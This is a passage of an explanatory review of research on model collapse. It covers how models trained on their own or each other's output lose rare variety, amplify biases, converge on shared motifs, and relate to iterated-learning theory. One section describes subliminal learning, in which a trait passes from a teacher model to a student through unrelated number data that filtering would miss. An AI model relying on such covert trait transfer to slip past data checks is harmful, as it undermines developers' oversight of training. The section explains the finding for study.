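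This finding casts doubt on some reports of rapid collapse, and Liu and Han identify one peer-reviewed study whose released data contain the telltale copies. The finding does not explain the results of Shumailov and colleagues, who used beam search, which involves no random numbers. It probably does not explain those of Guo and colleagues either, because they sampled at temperatures of 0.7 or lower, and Liu and Han saw no such loss at 0.7.

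Models still degraded when Liu and Han used correct seeds instead of the repeated one. Of eight models, five drifted slowly and three became incoherent within three rounds, although their diversity scores stayed high.

### From new pictures to copies

A loss of variety may also not show up in the variance. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, trained a chain of diffusion models, which are image generators that turn random noise into a picture, on small photographs. The first model trained on up to 32,768 real images, and each later model trained only on the previous model's output. With the largest set, the early models made pictures unlike any in their training data, but after several rounds the models could only copy the images they were trained on.

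Shi and colleagues measured the distance from each generated picture to the nearest training picture. This distance fell almost exponentially over the rounds as the models shifted to copying, and it fell faster when the chain began with fewer real images. The pictures gathered into many tight clusters, but the clusters were spread over about the same area as before. Variance may barely change when this happens, because ten thousand pictures copied from ten very different originals can have the same variance as ten thousand different pictures. Entropy, which falls when data points bunch together, tracked the shift to copying closely (a correlation of 0.91), while variance tracked it much less well. The researchers accept that variance takes an extremely large number of rounds to become negligible, but in their experiments the pictures became less diverse long before that.

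Lost tails also limit the benefit of more data. Developers rely on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as its training set grows. Part of that improvement comes from reaching rarer and rarer items. If an earlier model never produces certain items that together make up 2% of human text, a successor can't learn them from any amount of its output, so the successor's errors on that 2% remain. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) develop a theory of this effect in *A Tale of Tails*, supported by tests on an arithmetic task and on text from the language model Llama 2. They find that synthetic data can weaken or stop the usual gains from scale and make models lose skills. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that, in a simplified prediction task, one synthetic item per 1,000 can be enough to stop larger training sets from helping.

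### Models that learn from each other

The web contains the output of many models, so the AI text a new model is trained on will mostly come from other companies' systems. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, studied this case. They consider it impractical to replace all the old data at each update, because the published records of the Llama, GPT and Phi models suggest that developers reuse old data and add new web text. In their set-up, several developers share some public human data, have their own private data, and add the pooled output of everyone's models at each update.

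They analysed the mathematics for linear regression, a simple method that fits a weighted sum to data. At the start, each model depends only on the public data and its developer's private data. After the first exchange, it also depends on the other developers' private data, because the output they published contains traces of it. A model can therefore fill gaps that its own data could not. The exchange also moves the models towards a common answer. In experiments, language models similarly gained from ideas missing in their original data, while their performance on shared tasks became more alike.

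Suppose three models each know one regional dialect well. After some rounds of learning from one another, all three might know a little of every dialect and write in much the same mix. A test of any one model would then show more variety than before, but a reader who consults all three would find them more alike. Studies of a single chain cannot detect this loss of difference between models, and it may affect a culture that relies on a few popular models sooner.

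### What is in the tails

An item can be in the tail of a training set and still be common in life. Millions of people may speak a dialect that few of them write. An opinion that one person in twenty holds will seldom be the most likely answer to a question about the subject. The tail also includes unusual forms, such as a novel told backwards or a poem in a metre that went out of use two centuries ago. Shumailov and colleagues point out that rare events often matter to marginalised groups, so a model that loses those events also becomes less fair.

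Average scores are bad at detecting such losses. If a dialect accounts for 100 texts in a collection of ten million, a model could lose it completely with almost no effect on its perplexity or overall diversity score. Neither Shumailov and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tracked a particular dialect or minority opinion across rounds. The steady scores for meaning in Guo and colleagues' stories show that the texts stayed varied in subject matter, but not whether an unpopular view of any one subject survived.

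How rare a word is also depends on the prompt. Scots words are unlikely in English text as a whole but fairly likely after a paragraph in Scots. A large model might therefore write good Scots when asked but never otherwise. Whether the next model learns Scots from the web would then depend on how many people ask for it and publish the result. Researchers cannot measure that with a fixed set of English prompts.

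Small models in replacement loops are also an unreliable guide to this material for other reasons. A model with 125 million parameters may drop rare forms that a much larger one has room to keep. Discarding all the human text makes the loss look worse than it would be for a developer who keeps an archive. But the language-model experiments may hide part of the loss, because they restarted from a model already trained on human text and used human-written prompts in every round, which put some human variety back into the chain. The loops also leave out human writers, who might keep using a dialect that the models have dropped, or might give it up because their writing tools keep replacing it with the standard language.

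## How a model's leanings grow stronger with each round

Recursive training can also move a model's typical output steadily in one direction, an effect called directional bias amplification. Variance loss narrows the range of outputs but need not move its centre. If generated restaurant reviews average three stars, variance loss gradually turns them all into three-star reviews. Directional bias amplification might raise the average to four stars while the reviews vary as much as before.

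### Drift that a diversity score can miss

Suppose, as an illustration, that 60% of the texts on some question take one side and that a single choice of token settles which side a text takes. The odds are then 60 to 40, or 1.5. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises the odds to the power $1/T$, which is 1.25 at a temperature of 0.8. If every new model copies the frequencies in its training data exactly, the odds after $n$ rounds are

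$$1.5^{\,1.25^{n}}.$$

The majority's share grows to about 78% in five rounds and 98% in ten. This can happen even if nobody prefers that side, because a low temperature makes the more common side even more likely. A diversity measure would show the change, since the chance that two random texts disagree falls from 48% to 4%.

A preference from outside the model can instead make a rare trait more common. Suppose 10% of texts have an upbeat tone and readers' choices multiply the odds of that tone by 1.5 each round.

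| Round | Upbeat texts | Chance that two random texts differ in tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 18% |
| 3 | 27% | 40% |
| 6 | 56% | 49% |
| 11 | 91% | 17% |

Measured diversity rises for the first five rounds while the culture drifts. Someone who compared only the start and round 11 would find diversity almost unchanged, even though an unusual tone had become nearly universal. Researchers can detect such drift only by measuring the trait itself, so they have to suspect it beforehand.

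### When a model exaggerates its data

Training a model for accuracy may make it lean further than its training data. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of a program that tags photographs of women who work in healthcare. Two-thirds of the women are nurses and one-third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. The most accurate strategy is to tag every woman as a nurse, which is right two-thirds of the time. If users post their photographs with these tags, the next program learns from data in which even more of the women are labeled as nurses.

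A program that tagged a random two-thirds of the women as nurses would keep the proportions stable, but it would be right only five times in nine. Accuracy on each picture therefore conflicts with accuracy about the whole group. Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias in a model's output stays within a small amount $\delta$ of the bias in its training data, whatever that bias is. Random tagging has a $\delta$ of zero, while tagging every woman as a nurse raises the bias by 33 percentage points.

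They then ask how far such errors can build up. In each round, people label $m$ new examples and the current model labels $k$ more. Developers add both to the old data and train a new model on everything. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the model's bias can never differ from the original human bias by more than

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

To derive the formula, let $h = m/(m+k)$ be the human share of new data, and let $A$ be how far the model's bias has moved in the long run. By then, a fraction $h$ of the training data is human, so the data has moved by $(1-h)A$. The model adds at most $\delta$ to that, so $A \le (1-h)A + \delta$, which gives $A \le \delta/h$.

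If 75% of new data is human, the limit is $1.33\delta$, so an error of 2 percentage points per model could grow to 2.7 points. If only 10% is human, the limit is $10\delta$, and the same error could grow to 20 points. Dolezal and colleagues estimate that about 35% of new English web pages involve AI, which would put the multiplier near 1.5 if web pages behaved like labelled examples.

The proof assumes that people keep producing examples from the original distribution forever. If they start to tag photographs the way the program does, their new examples no longer pull the model back to where it started, and the limit no longer holds. The proof also requires that $\delta$ not grow as the dataset grows, and it leaves out people's choices about which outputs to post.

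### Dogs, cooks and quotation marks

Taori and Hashimoto tested the formula on three tasks. They trained image classifiers on a collection in which half the pictures showed dogs. When models labelled 80% of the new pictures, the share classified as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points after about 90 rounds. When models labelled half of the new pictures, it rose by 0.3 points. The classifiers also became more accurate overall as the dataset grew, so a developer would have had good reason to keep retraining.

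Their second task was to label who was doing what in photographs of everyday activities. The researchers chose activities in which women made up roughly 70% of the people in the human labels. The first model labelled 90% of the people as women, an error so large that the formula gave no useful limit. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when most of the added data was labelled by the model and 95% when half was. In activities where men were the majority, the share labelled as women dropped below 10%. An average over all activities could have hidden much of this, because the shifts in opposite directions partly cancel.

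For text, the researchers trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to complete sentences, and the model wrote 80% of the new completions. When they sampled at random from the most probable tokens, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the likeliest text, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the predicted limit, perhaps because beam search isn't guaranteed to be calibrated. With either method, 14.5% of the first model's completions were toxic, compared with 23% in the dataset. That share stayed the same with random sampling but fell to 11.5% with beam search, so a loop can also amplify a lean towards milder language.

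### Fairness collapse

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) use the term "fairness collapse" for growing bias between demographic groups that appears before the usual signs of a deteriorating model. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 professional biographies, and then on biographies it had generated. In some runs, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so about half of the text stayed human. In others, it wrote a new biography after seeing three real ones. The researchers either kept training the same model (the recursive runs) or restarted from the same initial model in each round.

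To measure bias, the researchers asked each model to choose between a person's real profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. For each of 28 professions, they calculated the difference between the model's accuracy for men and its accuracy for women. The equal-opportunity gap is the root mean square of these differences, in percentage points.

| Training data after the initial human round | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
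|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Continued openings, recursive | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| New biographies, recursive | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Continued openings, restarted | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| New biographies, restarted | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The paper's best evidence is that the gap was wider than at the start in every synthetic round, while further training on human biographies slightly narrowed it. In the recursive runs with new biographies, however, the gap didn't keep growing. It rose to 18.8 and then fell almost to where it began. By the end, that model scored 24.6% on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge on which guessing would yield 25%. It also chose the right profession less often (72%, down from 80%). The gap may have narrowed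 because the model was doing badly on everyone's biographies. For attorneys, it shrank from 44 points to 0.2 in three rounds, which can happen when a model treats men and women alike, but also when it gives the same answer to every biography.

Other measures of bias moved differently. On CrowS-Pairs, a test that pairs stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped ones, the model initially favoured the stereotype in 57.8% of pairs. In the recursive runs this score rose and fell without a trend, ending at 55.6% with continued openings and 58.8% with new biographies. A third measure, SoFA, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02 with continued openings. With new biographies it rose to 0.79 by the third round, then fell to 0.71.

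The evidence that unfairness appears before the model degrades is also weaker than it looks. Proskurina and colleagues cite perplexity, which improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the recursive runs with continued openings, but they measured it on each round's own training text. Generated text is easier to predict, so the improvement hardly shows that the model had not degraded. MMLU scores in those runs had already dropped from 42.1% to 33.8% by the fourth round, when the gap made its largest jump. Much of that drop probably comes from repeated training on a small dataset, since the score also fell to 34.6% with human biographies alone. The restarted runs are better evidence for the claim, because their MMLU scores ended at 39.1% and 37.3% while the gap had grown by about five points.

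The gap is also a weak measure of direction because squaring the differences removes their sign, so erratic swings raise it as much as steady drift does. For the profession "model", the difference moved from 21 points in women's favour to 24 in men's between the last two recursive rounds with continued openings. The results for nurses in the same runs look much more like amplification. The model started out 9 points better at recognising women as nurses than men, and this lead grew to 43 points. But when the researchers restarted the model each round, the lead jumped between 8 and 49 points and ended at 12.

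For most professions, the variety of vocabulary changed only modestly while these differences changed a great deal, so a developer who monitored only vocabulary would have noticed little. Still, the study covers one small model, one dataset and one kind of bias, and its tables give no margins of error.

### How selection steers the loop

People rarely post everything a model produces. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB consists of these enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from users' choices. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when models are repeatedly trained on data selected this way, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

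In their model, each possible output $x$ has a reward $r(x)$, a number that expresses how much people like it. A user sees $K$ outputs and picks one with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, and the next model trains on the winners. When $K$ is very large, the probability of $x$ changes from $p_t(x)$ to

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\text{average of } e^{r} \text{ under } p_t}.$$

Every round multiplies the odds of one output against another by the same factor, as in the example of the upbeat texts. That example assumes each user chooses from very many drafts. If each user saw only two drafts and picked the upbeat one 60% of the time when they differed, upbeat texts would first make up more than half in round 12 instead of round 6.

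The formula also describes preference tuning when developers penalise the model for departing from its original behaviour. Ferbach and colleagues show that $t$ rounds of selection have the same effect as tuning with a penalty of strength $1/t$, so the equivalent penalty weakens with every round. Users who share their favourite pictures are therefore tuning future models without knowing it.

Selection moves the average and eventually destroys variety. The researchers prove that if a loop uses only selected output, the average of $e^{r}$ rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of $e^{r}$, until only the outputs with the highest reward remain. Outputs that people like equally well keep their original proportions. In theory, people who cared only about sharpness would not change the ratio of sharp cat images to sharp dog images.

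A preference for one quality can also strengthen others. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on small photographs of ten kinds of object and animal. In each round it made 50,000 pictures, and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes came to dominate the output. The researchers then rewarded confidence about any of the ten classes equally. The proportions still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When real photographs made up two-thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly balanced, although the average reward still rose before levelling off.

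The result depends on who selects the outputs. The raters for one widely used set of AI images came mostly from Western, educated and wealthy societies, according to its documentation. People can also choose outputs in order to mislead a model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulated this and found that a limited amount of real data did not undo the damage.

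Ferbach and colleagues assume that preferences stay fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let preferences drift towards whatever the model produces. When the model trains only on selected output, the system has many possible end points, and an early advantage can decide which output dominates. In one experiment, the share of aeroplane images grew from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the simulated users started out preferring cats, cat images became dominant instead. When real photographs made up 90% of the training data, the classes stayed close to equal.

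This experiment provides little evidence about shifting tastes, however. The simulated users completely preferred aeroplanes from the first round, and over 20 rounds the model's output could account for at most 18% of their preference. A fixed preference would have led to nearly the same result. The proof of lock-in is also narrower than the paper's summary suggests. For classes with no features in common, it applies only once one class makes up more than seven-eighths of the output and users already strongly prefer it. Whether a slight early lead would be enough to cause lock-in remains an open question.

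### Do different models lean the same way?

In a training set that mixes the output of many models, opposing leanings largely cancel, as when half the models favour British spelling and half American. But if all of them favour the same metaphor, every source pushes the next model towards it. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for such agreement. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 answers per request from each, and used a program to score how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

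Answers from the same model were very alike, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced identical mottos for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or training on synthetic text may be the cause, but the companies do not publish enough to check.

These scores are hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues note that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but only as a reference for the scale. Answers to the same request share a subject, vocabulary and format even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of answers with different ideas typically score 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the least similar pairs of models, and that 20% to 32% of these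 answer pairs score above 0.8. Much of the apparent agreement may therefore come from answering the same request. That does not explain all of it, because pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 750 answers from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and found a river in 80.5% of them, followed by many rarer images. They found a river in 90.2% of the answers that Jiang's team shared from 43 other models, and weaving in only 3.3%. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tested. Their criticism weakens the claim of a general hivemind, but their counts show that models strongly favour the same metaphor for time.

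Neither team collected answers from people, so it is unclear whether the models exaggerate a human habit or just reproduce it. Rivers are an old human metaphor for time, and a classroom of students might choose them just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that different prompts make answers more varied, so the models can still produce the alternatives. But if most users accept the first answer, most of the metaphors for time in the next training set will be rivers.

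Developers often use automated judges to select training data, and using the same judges could strengthen a leaning their models already share. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of a large set of answers, and found that automated judges matched the human ratings less well where the raters disagreed with one another. A training loop that relies on such judges could favour one taste on questions where people's tastes differ.

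### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Subliminal learning suggests that removing every text that expresses a leaning may not always stop it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who told one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue lists of numbers. They trained a second model, the student, on those numbers. Although the lists contained no mention of cats, the student sometimes developed a preference for cats as well. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in smaller models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

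A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that teacher and student start with identical weights (the adjustable numbers in a network) and that the obsession acts like a small change $\Delta$ to the teacher's weights. For an input $x$, their outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how strongly each weight affects the output for $x$. A small training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

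$$\Delta^{\top}(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The overlap is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject tends to pull the student's weights towards the teacher's. Those weights also affect the student's answers about animals. The calculation doesn't guarantee that the effect will be large enough to notice, and it doesn't apply to models that started from different weights. The risk would therefore be greatest when a company trains a new version of a model on output from an older version that started from the same weights, and smaller when the training data is the mix of different models' output found on the web.

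Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a cheap training method that leaves the original weights fixed and adjusts a small set of added ones. If that is right, the effect would matter little in pre-training, where developers adjust all the weights. OpenAI does not disclose how its training service for customers works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the results for its models depend on LoRA.

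## What repeated copying converges on

Fifteen years before ChatGPT, cognitive scientists had worked out what one kind of repeated copying converges on. In this process, called iterated learning, each learner learns from what the previous learner produced. Children learn language this way, from people who were once learners themselves.

### A chain that forgets where it started

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analysed chains of idealised learners who reason by the rules of probability. Each learner starts with a prior, a probability for every hypothesis before seeing any evidence, and combines it with the evidence to get a posterior. The prior includes everything that makes one hypothesis easier to adopt than another, such as limited memory or experience in other areas, so it need not be inborn.

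The learners then sample from the posterior, so if they consider a hypothesis 70% likely, they have a 70% chance of adopting it. Griffiths and Kalish proved that if all learners have the same prior, the chance that a learner adopts a given hypothesis eventually matches its prior probability, whatever the first learner saw.

As an illustration, suppose English speakers use either "dived" or "dove" as the past tense of "dive", and that every learner's prior is 70% for "dived" and 30% for "dove". Each learner hears one word from a random speaker of the previous generation. Slips and mishearings make that word the right signal of the speaker's variant only 80% of the time. A learner who hears "dived" adopts it with a probability of

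$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.8}{0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2} \approx 0.90,$$

and by the same rule a learner who hears "dove" still adopts "dived" with a probability of about 0.37. If everyone starts with "dove", 20% of the next generation hear "dived" and 80% hear "dove", so 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.37, or 47.5%, adopt "dived". Repeating the calculation gives the first column of results below.

| Generation | "Dived", if nobody used it at first | "Dived", if everybody used it at first | "Dived", if nobody used it and each learner hears ten words |
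|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 79.6% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 62.8% | 73.1% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 67.7% | 71.0% | 10.8% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 70.3% | 14.0% |
| Eventually | 70% | 70% | 70% |

It is easy to check that the prior is a resting point. Suppose that variants $h$ are already as common as the prior $P(h)$, so that learners meet evidence $d$ with probability $P(d)$. The share of the next generation that adopts $h$ is then

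$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid h)\,P(h) = P(h).$$

The chain reaches this point wherever it starts, as long as learners can move from any variant to any other, because the first generation's speech enters the chain only once, while the prior affects every generation.

Variety grows in the first column, from none to a 70/30 mix, because a prior that gives "dived" some probability can bring it back even when nobody says it. Shumailov and colleagues proved that a chain of models must eventually repeat one item forever, but in their chain a lost item cannot return. Convergence to the prior can look like drift, a loss of variety or a gain, depending on where the chain starts.

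More evidence slows the chain but does not change where it ends. When each learner gets ten words instead of one, "dived" takes about 60 generations rather than three to become equally common. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) proposes a way of training that prevents the prior from moving the chain away from where it began. The method preserves the initial set of hypotheses, but their proportions can still change. A culture might keep all its dialects this way and lose any record of how common each one was.

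### When learners pick the likeliest answer

This result depends on sampling. If learners always choose the more probable variant, those who hear "dived" adopt "dived" and those who hear "dove" adopt "dove", because "dove" is then more probable, at 63% to 37%. The prior then has no effect, and the population ends up split 50/50. With a prior of 85% for "dived", the same learners would choose "dived" whatever they heard, and "dove" would vanish in one generation.

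Such learners can also exaggerate a weak preference, so that it has the same long-run effect as a strong one. Suppose half of the words are too mumbled to tell apart. For those words, learners choose "dived", which their prior favors. By the formula Griffiths and Kalish derive for this case, "dived" ends at 86% for any prior between just over 50% and just under 80%.

Griffiths and Kalish note that the usual method of training neural networks can be interpreted as choosing the most likely hypothesis. They also show that learners who average their predictions over all hypotheses produce the same data as learners who sample a hypothesis. A network trained to match next-token frequencies arguably does something similar to averaging, so it is unclear which version of the theory applies to language models.

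People seem to behave roughly as the theory predicts. Kalish, Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky (2007) tested chains of people who learned from examples how one quantity depended on another. Each person's answers became the next person's examples. The chains converged on the relationship that learners were already biased towards, a straight line in which both quantities rise together. According to a later summary of the experiment, this took one to four generations, whatever relationship the chain started with.

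### Why languages do not shrink to one word

If learners preferred only what was easy to learn, a language could shrink to almost nothing. For a language that has to name ten shapes in ten colours, one word for everything would be the easiest to learn, but useless. A hundred unrelated words would be precise, but someone who had heard 30 of them could not guess the other 70. A compositional language, in which the meaning of an expression comes from the meanings of its parts, needs only ten colour words and ten shape words, so someone who has heard 30 combinations could name nearly all 100.

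Learning favours languages that can be compressed into a few rules, while communication favours languages that keep different meanings apart. *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues, 2015) studied this trade-off with simulated learners and with people in a laboratory. Structure appeared when both pressures were present. Without the need to communicate, the languages lost distinctions that their users would have needed.

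Theorists have not settled how much the quantity of evidence matters. Kirby, Griffiths and Smith (2014), in *Iterated learning and the evolution of language*, describe compositional structure as an adaptation to the bottleneck created when each learner hears only a small part of the language. But in simulations by Griffiths and Kalish, learners who sampled a language according to its posterior probability ended with compositional languages only as often as their prior favoured them, no matter how much they heard. The bottleneck did matter for learners who chose the most probable language. When their prior gave compositional languages half the probability and they heard only one or two utterances, only compositional languages survived.

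Neural networks can also develop this structure. In *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020), networks had to communicate about coloured shapes, and the researchers scored how closely similarities in form followed similarities in meaning. They repeatedly reset some networks so that new learners had to acquire the language. One language produced this way scored 0.93, and its first symbol gave the colour and its second the shape. A language from networks that were never reset scored 0.23. Repeated copying can thus create order, at least when the copies have to serve some purpose.

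### Two language models over ten generations

Yi Ren and colleagues applied the theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). According to Guo, Wu and Yiu in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), they proved that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's prior biases if in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference. In-context learning means that a model picks up a pattern from examples in the prompt without changing its weights. The Bayesian condition is demanding, and *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) acknowledges that neural networks are still far from ideal Bayesian learners.

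Guo, Wu and Yiu tested the theory by changing the weights as well. They used two models of about seven billion parameters each, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained the first generation on 50,000 passages from a large text collection. Each model then continued 50-token prompts to produce 50,000 new passages for training the next generation.

Every generation restarted from the same base model, so only the text passed down the chain. This design matches the theory, in which every learner has the same prior, and it prevents damage from building up in the weights. But the prior in this experiment is a network already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. In a chain of models trained from scratch, the prior would be whatever the architecture and training method favour, which contains no human culture. The experiment therefore cannot show where such a chain would end.

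The researchers compared three ways of choosing the training text: keeping all of it, keeping a random 70%, and keeping the best 70% as judged by a larger LLaMA-2 model. That model scored whether a reader could recover information from a passage, whether its statements were consistent, and whether its meaning survived a summary. The researchers meant this scoring to stand in for the need to communicate.

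They measured compositionality by comparing pairs of sentences. For example, "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" have the same roles in the same grammatical pattern. Scores are high when sentences with similar roles also have similar patterns. Human-written text scored 0.43 on average.

| LLaMA-2 condition | Starting text | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
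| Everything kept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random 70% kept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Best 70% kept | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Everything kept, starting from artificial regular text | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

Guo, Wu and Yiu attribute the rise and fall to simplification. At first the models drop irregular ways of saying things, so form follows meaning more closely. As they simplify further, too few forms remain to tell the meanings apart. Mistral's score also rose and then fell, from 0.41 to 0.48 to 0.34. Selecting the best passages kept the score above the human level, so the filter produced text more regular than people's instead of preserving human usage.

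Other features declined at different speeds. After ten unfiltered generations, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original variety, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions and "It was John who called", disappeared much sooner than simple statements. The number of different words halved, from about 28,400 to 14,200.

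### How far to trust the result

The study is a single paper with five runs per condition. The researchers say that with so few runs, their 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value only 81% to 83% of the time. The best-supported result is the large fall in compositionality, which appears in both models. Reviewers for CoNLL, a conference on computational language learning, commented on the paper, and the researchers say their code is public.

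The explanation for the earlier rise is less certain. To rule out that the first models were just cleaning up messy human text, the researchers began one chain with artificial text that was already fully regular. That chain's score rose by only 0.02, and the paper reports no separate test of that rise. A rise followed by a fall is also less distinctive than the paper claims. Guo, Shang and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in the grammatical variety of scientific abstracts, apparently because of strings of links.

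The filter does not isolate the effect of communication either. It removes incoherent passages, and training on coherent text might preserve sentence structure for reasons unrelated to communication. A random filter cannot test this, because it removes good and bad passages alike. The researchers repeated the experiment with a judge from another model family and got nearly the same score, 0.47, so the filter probably wasn't just favouring LLaMA-like text. The judge's criterion does seem to matter, since the grammar filter in Guo, Shang and colleagues' study made variety fall faster.

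Some of the numbers need an independent check. The unfiltered LLaMA-2 runs all finished between 0.29 and 0.33, yet the effect size reported for the quality filter implies the filtered runs varied at least three times as much. The paper also treats a falling Zipf exponent as evidence of narrowing, although a lower exponent normally means words are used more evenly.

Irregular verb forms became 43% less common in unfiltered English text, and the last generation's output included sentences such as "He goed to the store". This is the most surprising result, because "went" is vastly more common than "goed" in ordinary text, so losing rare forms should strengthen "went". It is also the result most in need of replication. If other researchers find the same forms, that would be good evidence that models have a bias toward regular grammar strong enough to override frequency.

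### Lighthouses and cathedrals without retraining

A loop can settle on familiar material even when no model learns anything. The clearest example is the image-and-caption experiment described earlier, in which a prime minister gave way to an empty room. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to the captioning model LLaVA. They started with 100 prompts that a search program had made as different from one another as it could, and ran each prompt for 100 rounds at each of seven temperatures, for 700 runs in total.

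The captions soon had little to do with the original scene, and after about 20 rounds the change per round levelled off. Common end points included stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, palatial rooms and city streets at night. A higher temperature made each step more variable but led to much the same subjects.

The experiment shows which pictures two fixed models converge on under one set of instructions, much as a chain of learners converges on its prior. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) presented these results as a clue to what happens when AI trains on its own output, but neither model was trained during the experiment, so it cannot show how training changes a model's tendencies.

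The instructions probably helped produce those pictures. In every round, the captioning model had to describe the image "in vivid, artistic terms" in no more than 50 words. A short caption leaves out most of a picture, so the image generator has to fill the gaps with typical details. A request for artistic language may also turn an ordinary building into a dramatic one. The team tried longer captions with another image generator but found that similarity scores could not be compared across caption lengths. The study doesn't show whether a plain request for names, actions and positions would have kept the prime minister in the picture.

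Hintze and colleagues also ran 16 combinations of four image generators and four captioning models, and all of them ended in clusters of similar images. The choice of captioning model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the captions changed from step to step, while the image generator explained 0.2%. Better captions might therefore do more than better images to keep the loop on its subject.

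The evidence for the paper's most quoted number, 12 motifs, is weaker than the evidence for convergence. The researchers grouped the final captions with a method that divides any collection into as many groups as the user requests, and they chose the number by a rule of thumb. That rule gave roughly 15 to 20 groups for most individual temperatures but 12 for all temperatures combined. A whole collection cannot contain fewer motifs than one of its parts, so the 12 groups are a coarse summary. They include themes as broad as sport, food and landscapes with animals, which hardly fits the paper's claim that all runs reached "nearly identical visuals".

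*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) reports another loop of images and descriptions, started from either text or photographs of faces showing different emotions. From the second round onwards, each image was generally very similar to the one before it. This supports the finding that such loops settle quickly, but does not show that they settle in the same place regardless of where they start.

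### People do more than copy

These loops realistically model some automated work, such as a chain of programs that write, illustrate and summarise product descriptions while nobody looks at the intermediate steps. In most of culture, people see those steps and would probably try again if, for example, they asked for a picture of a prime minister and got an empty room.

Even a mild preference can change where a chain ends. In the "dived" and "dove" example, suppose people like the sound of "dove" and repeat it twice as often. If $x$ is the share who use "dived", the probability that a learner hears "dived" is now $x/(2-x)$ instead of $x$. When each learner hears one word, "dived" settles at 62% instead of 70%. When each learner hears ten words, it settles at about 7%.

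The difference is so large because learners with plenty of evidence rarely fall back on their prior, while the preference for "dove" applies at full strength in every generation. Language models learn from vast amounts of text, so what people choose to publish and repeat may affect the end point more than a model's prior does. Those choices can also narrow the culture. Griffiths and Kalish assumed for their population result that speakers of every language are equally likely to pass it on, and they warn that selection could easily upset their conclusions.

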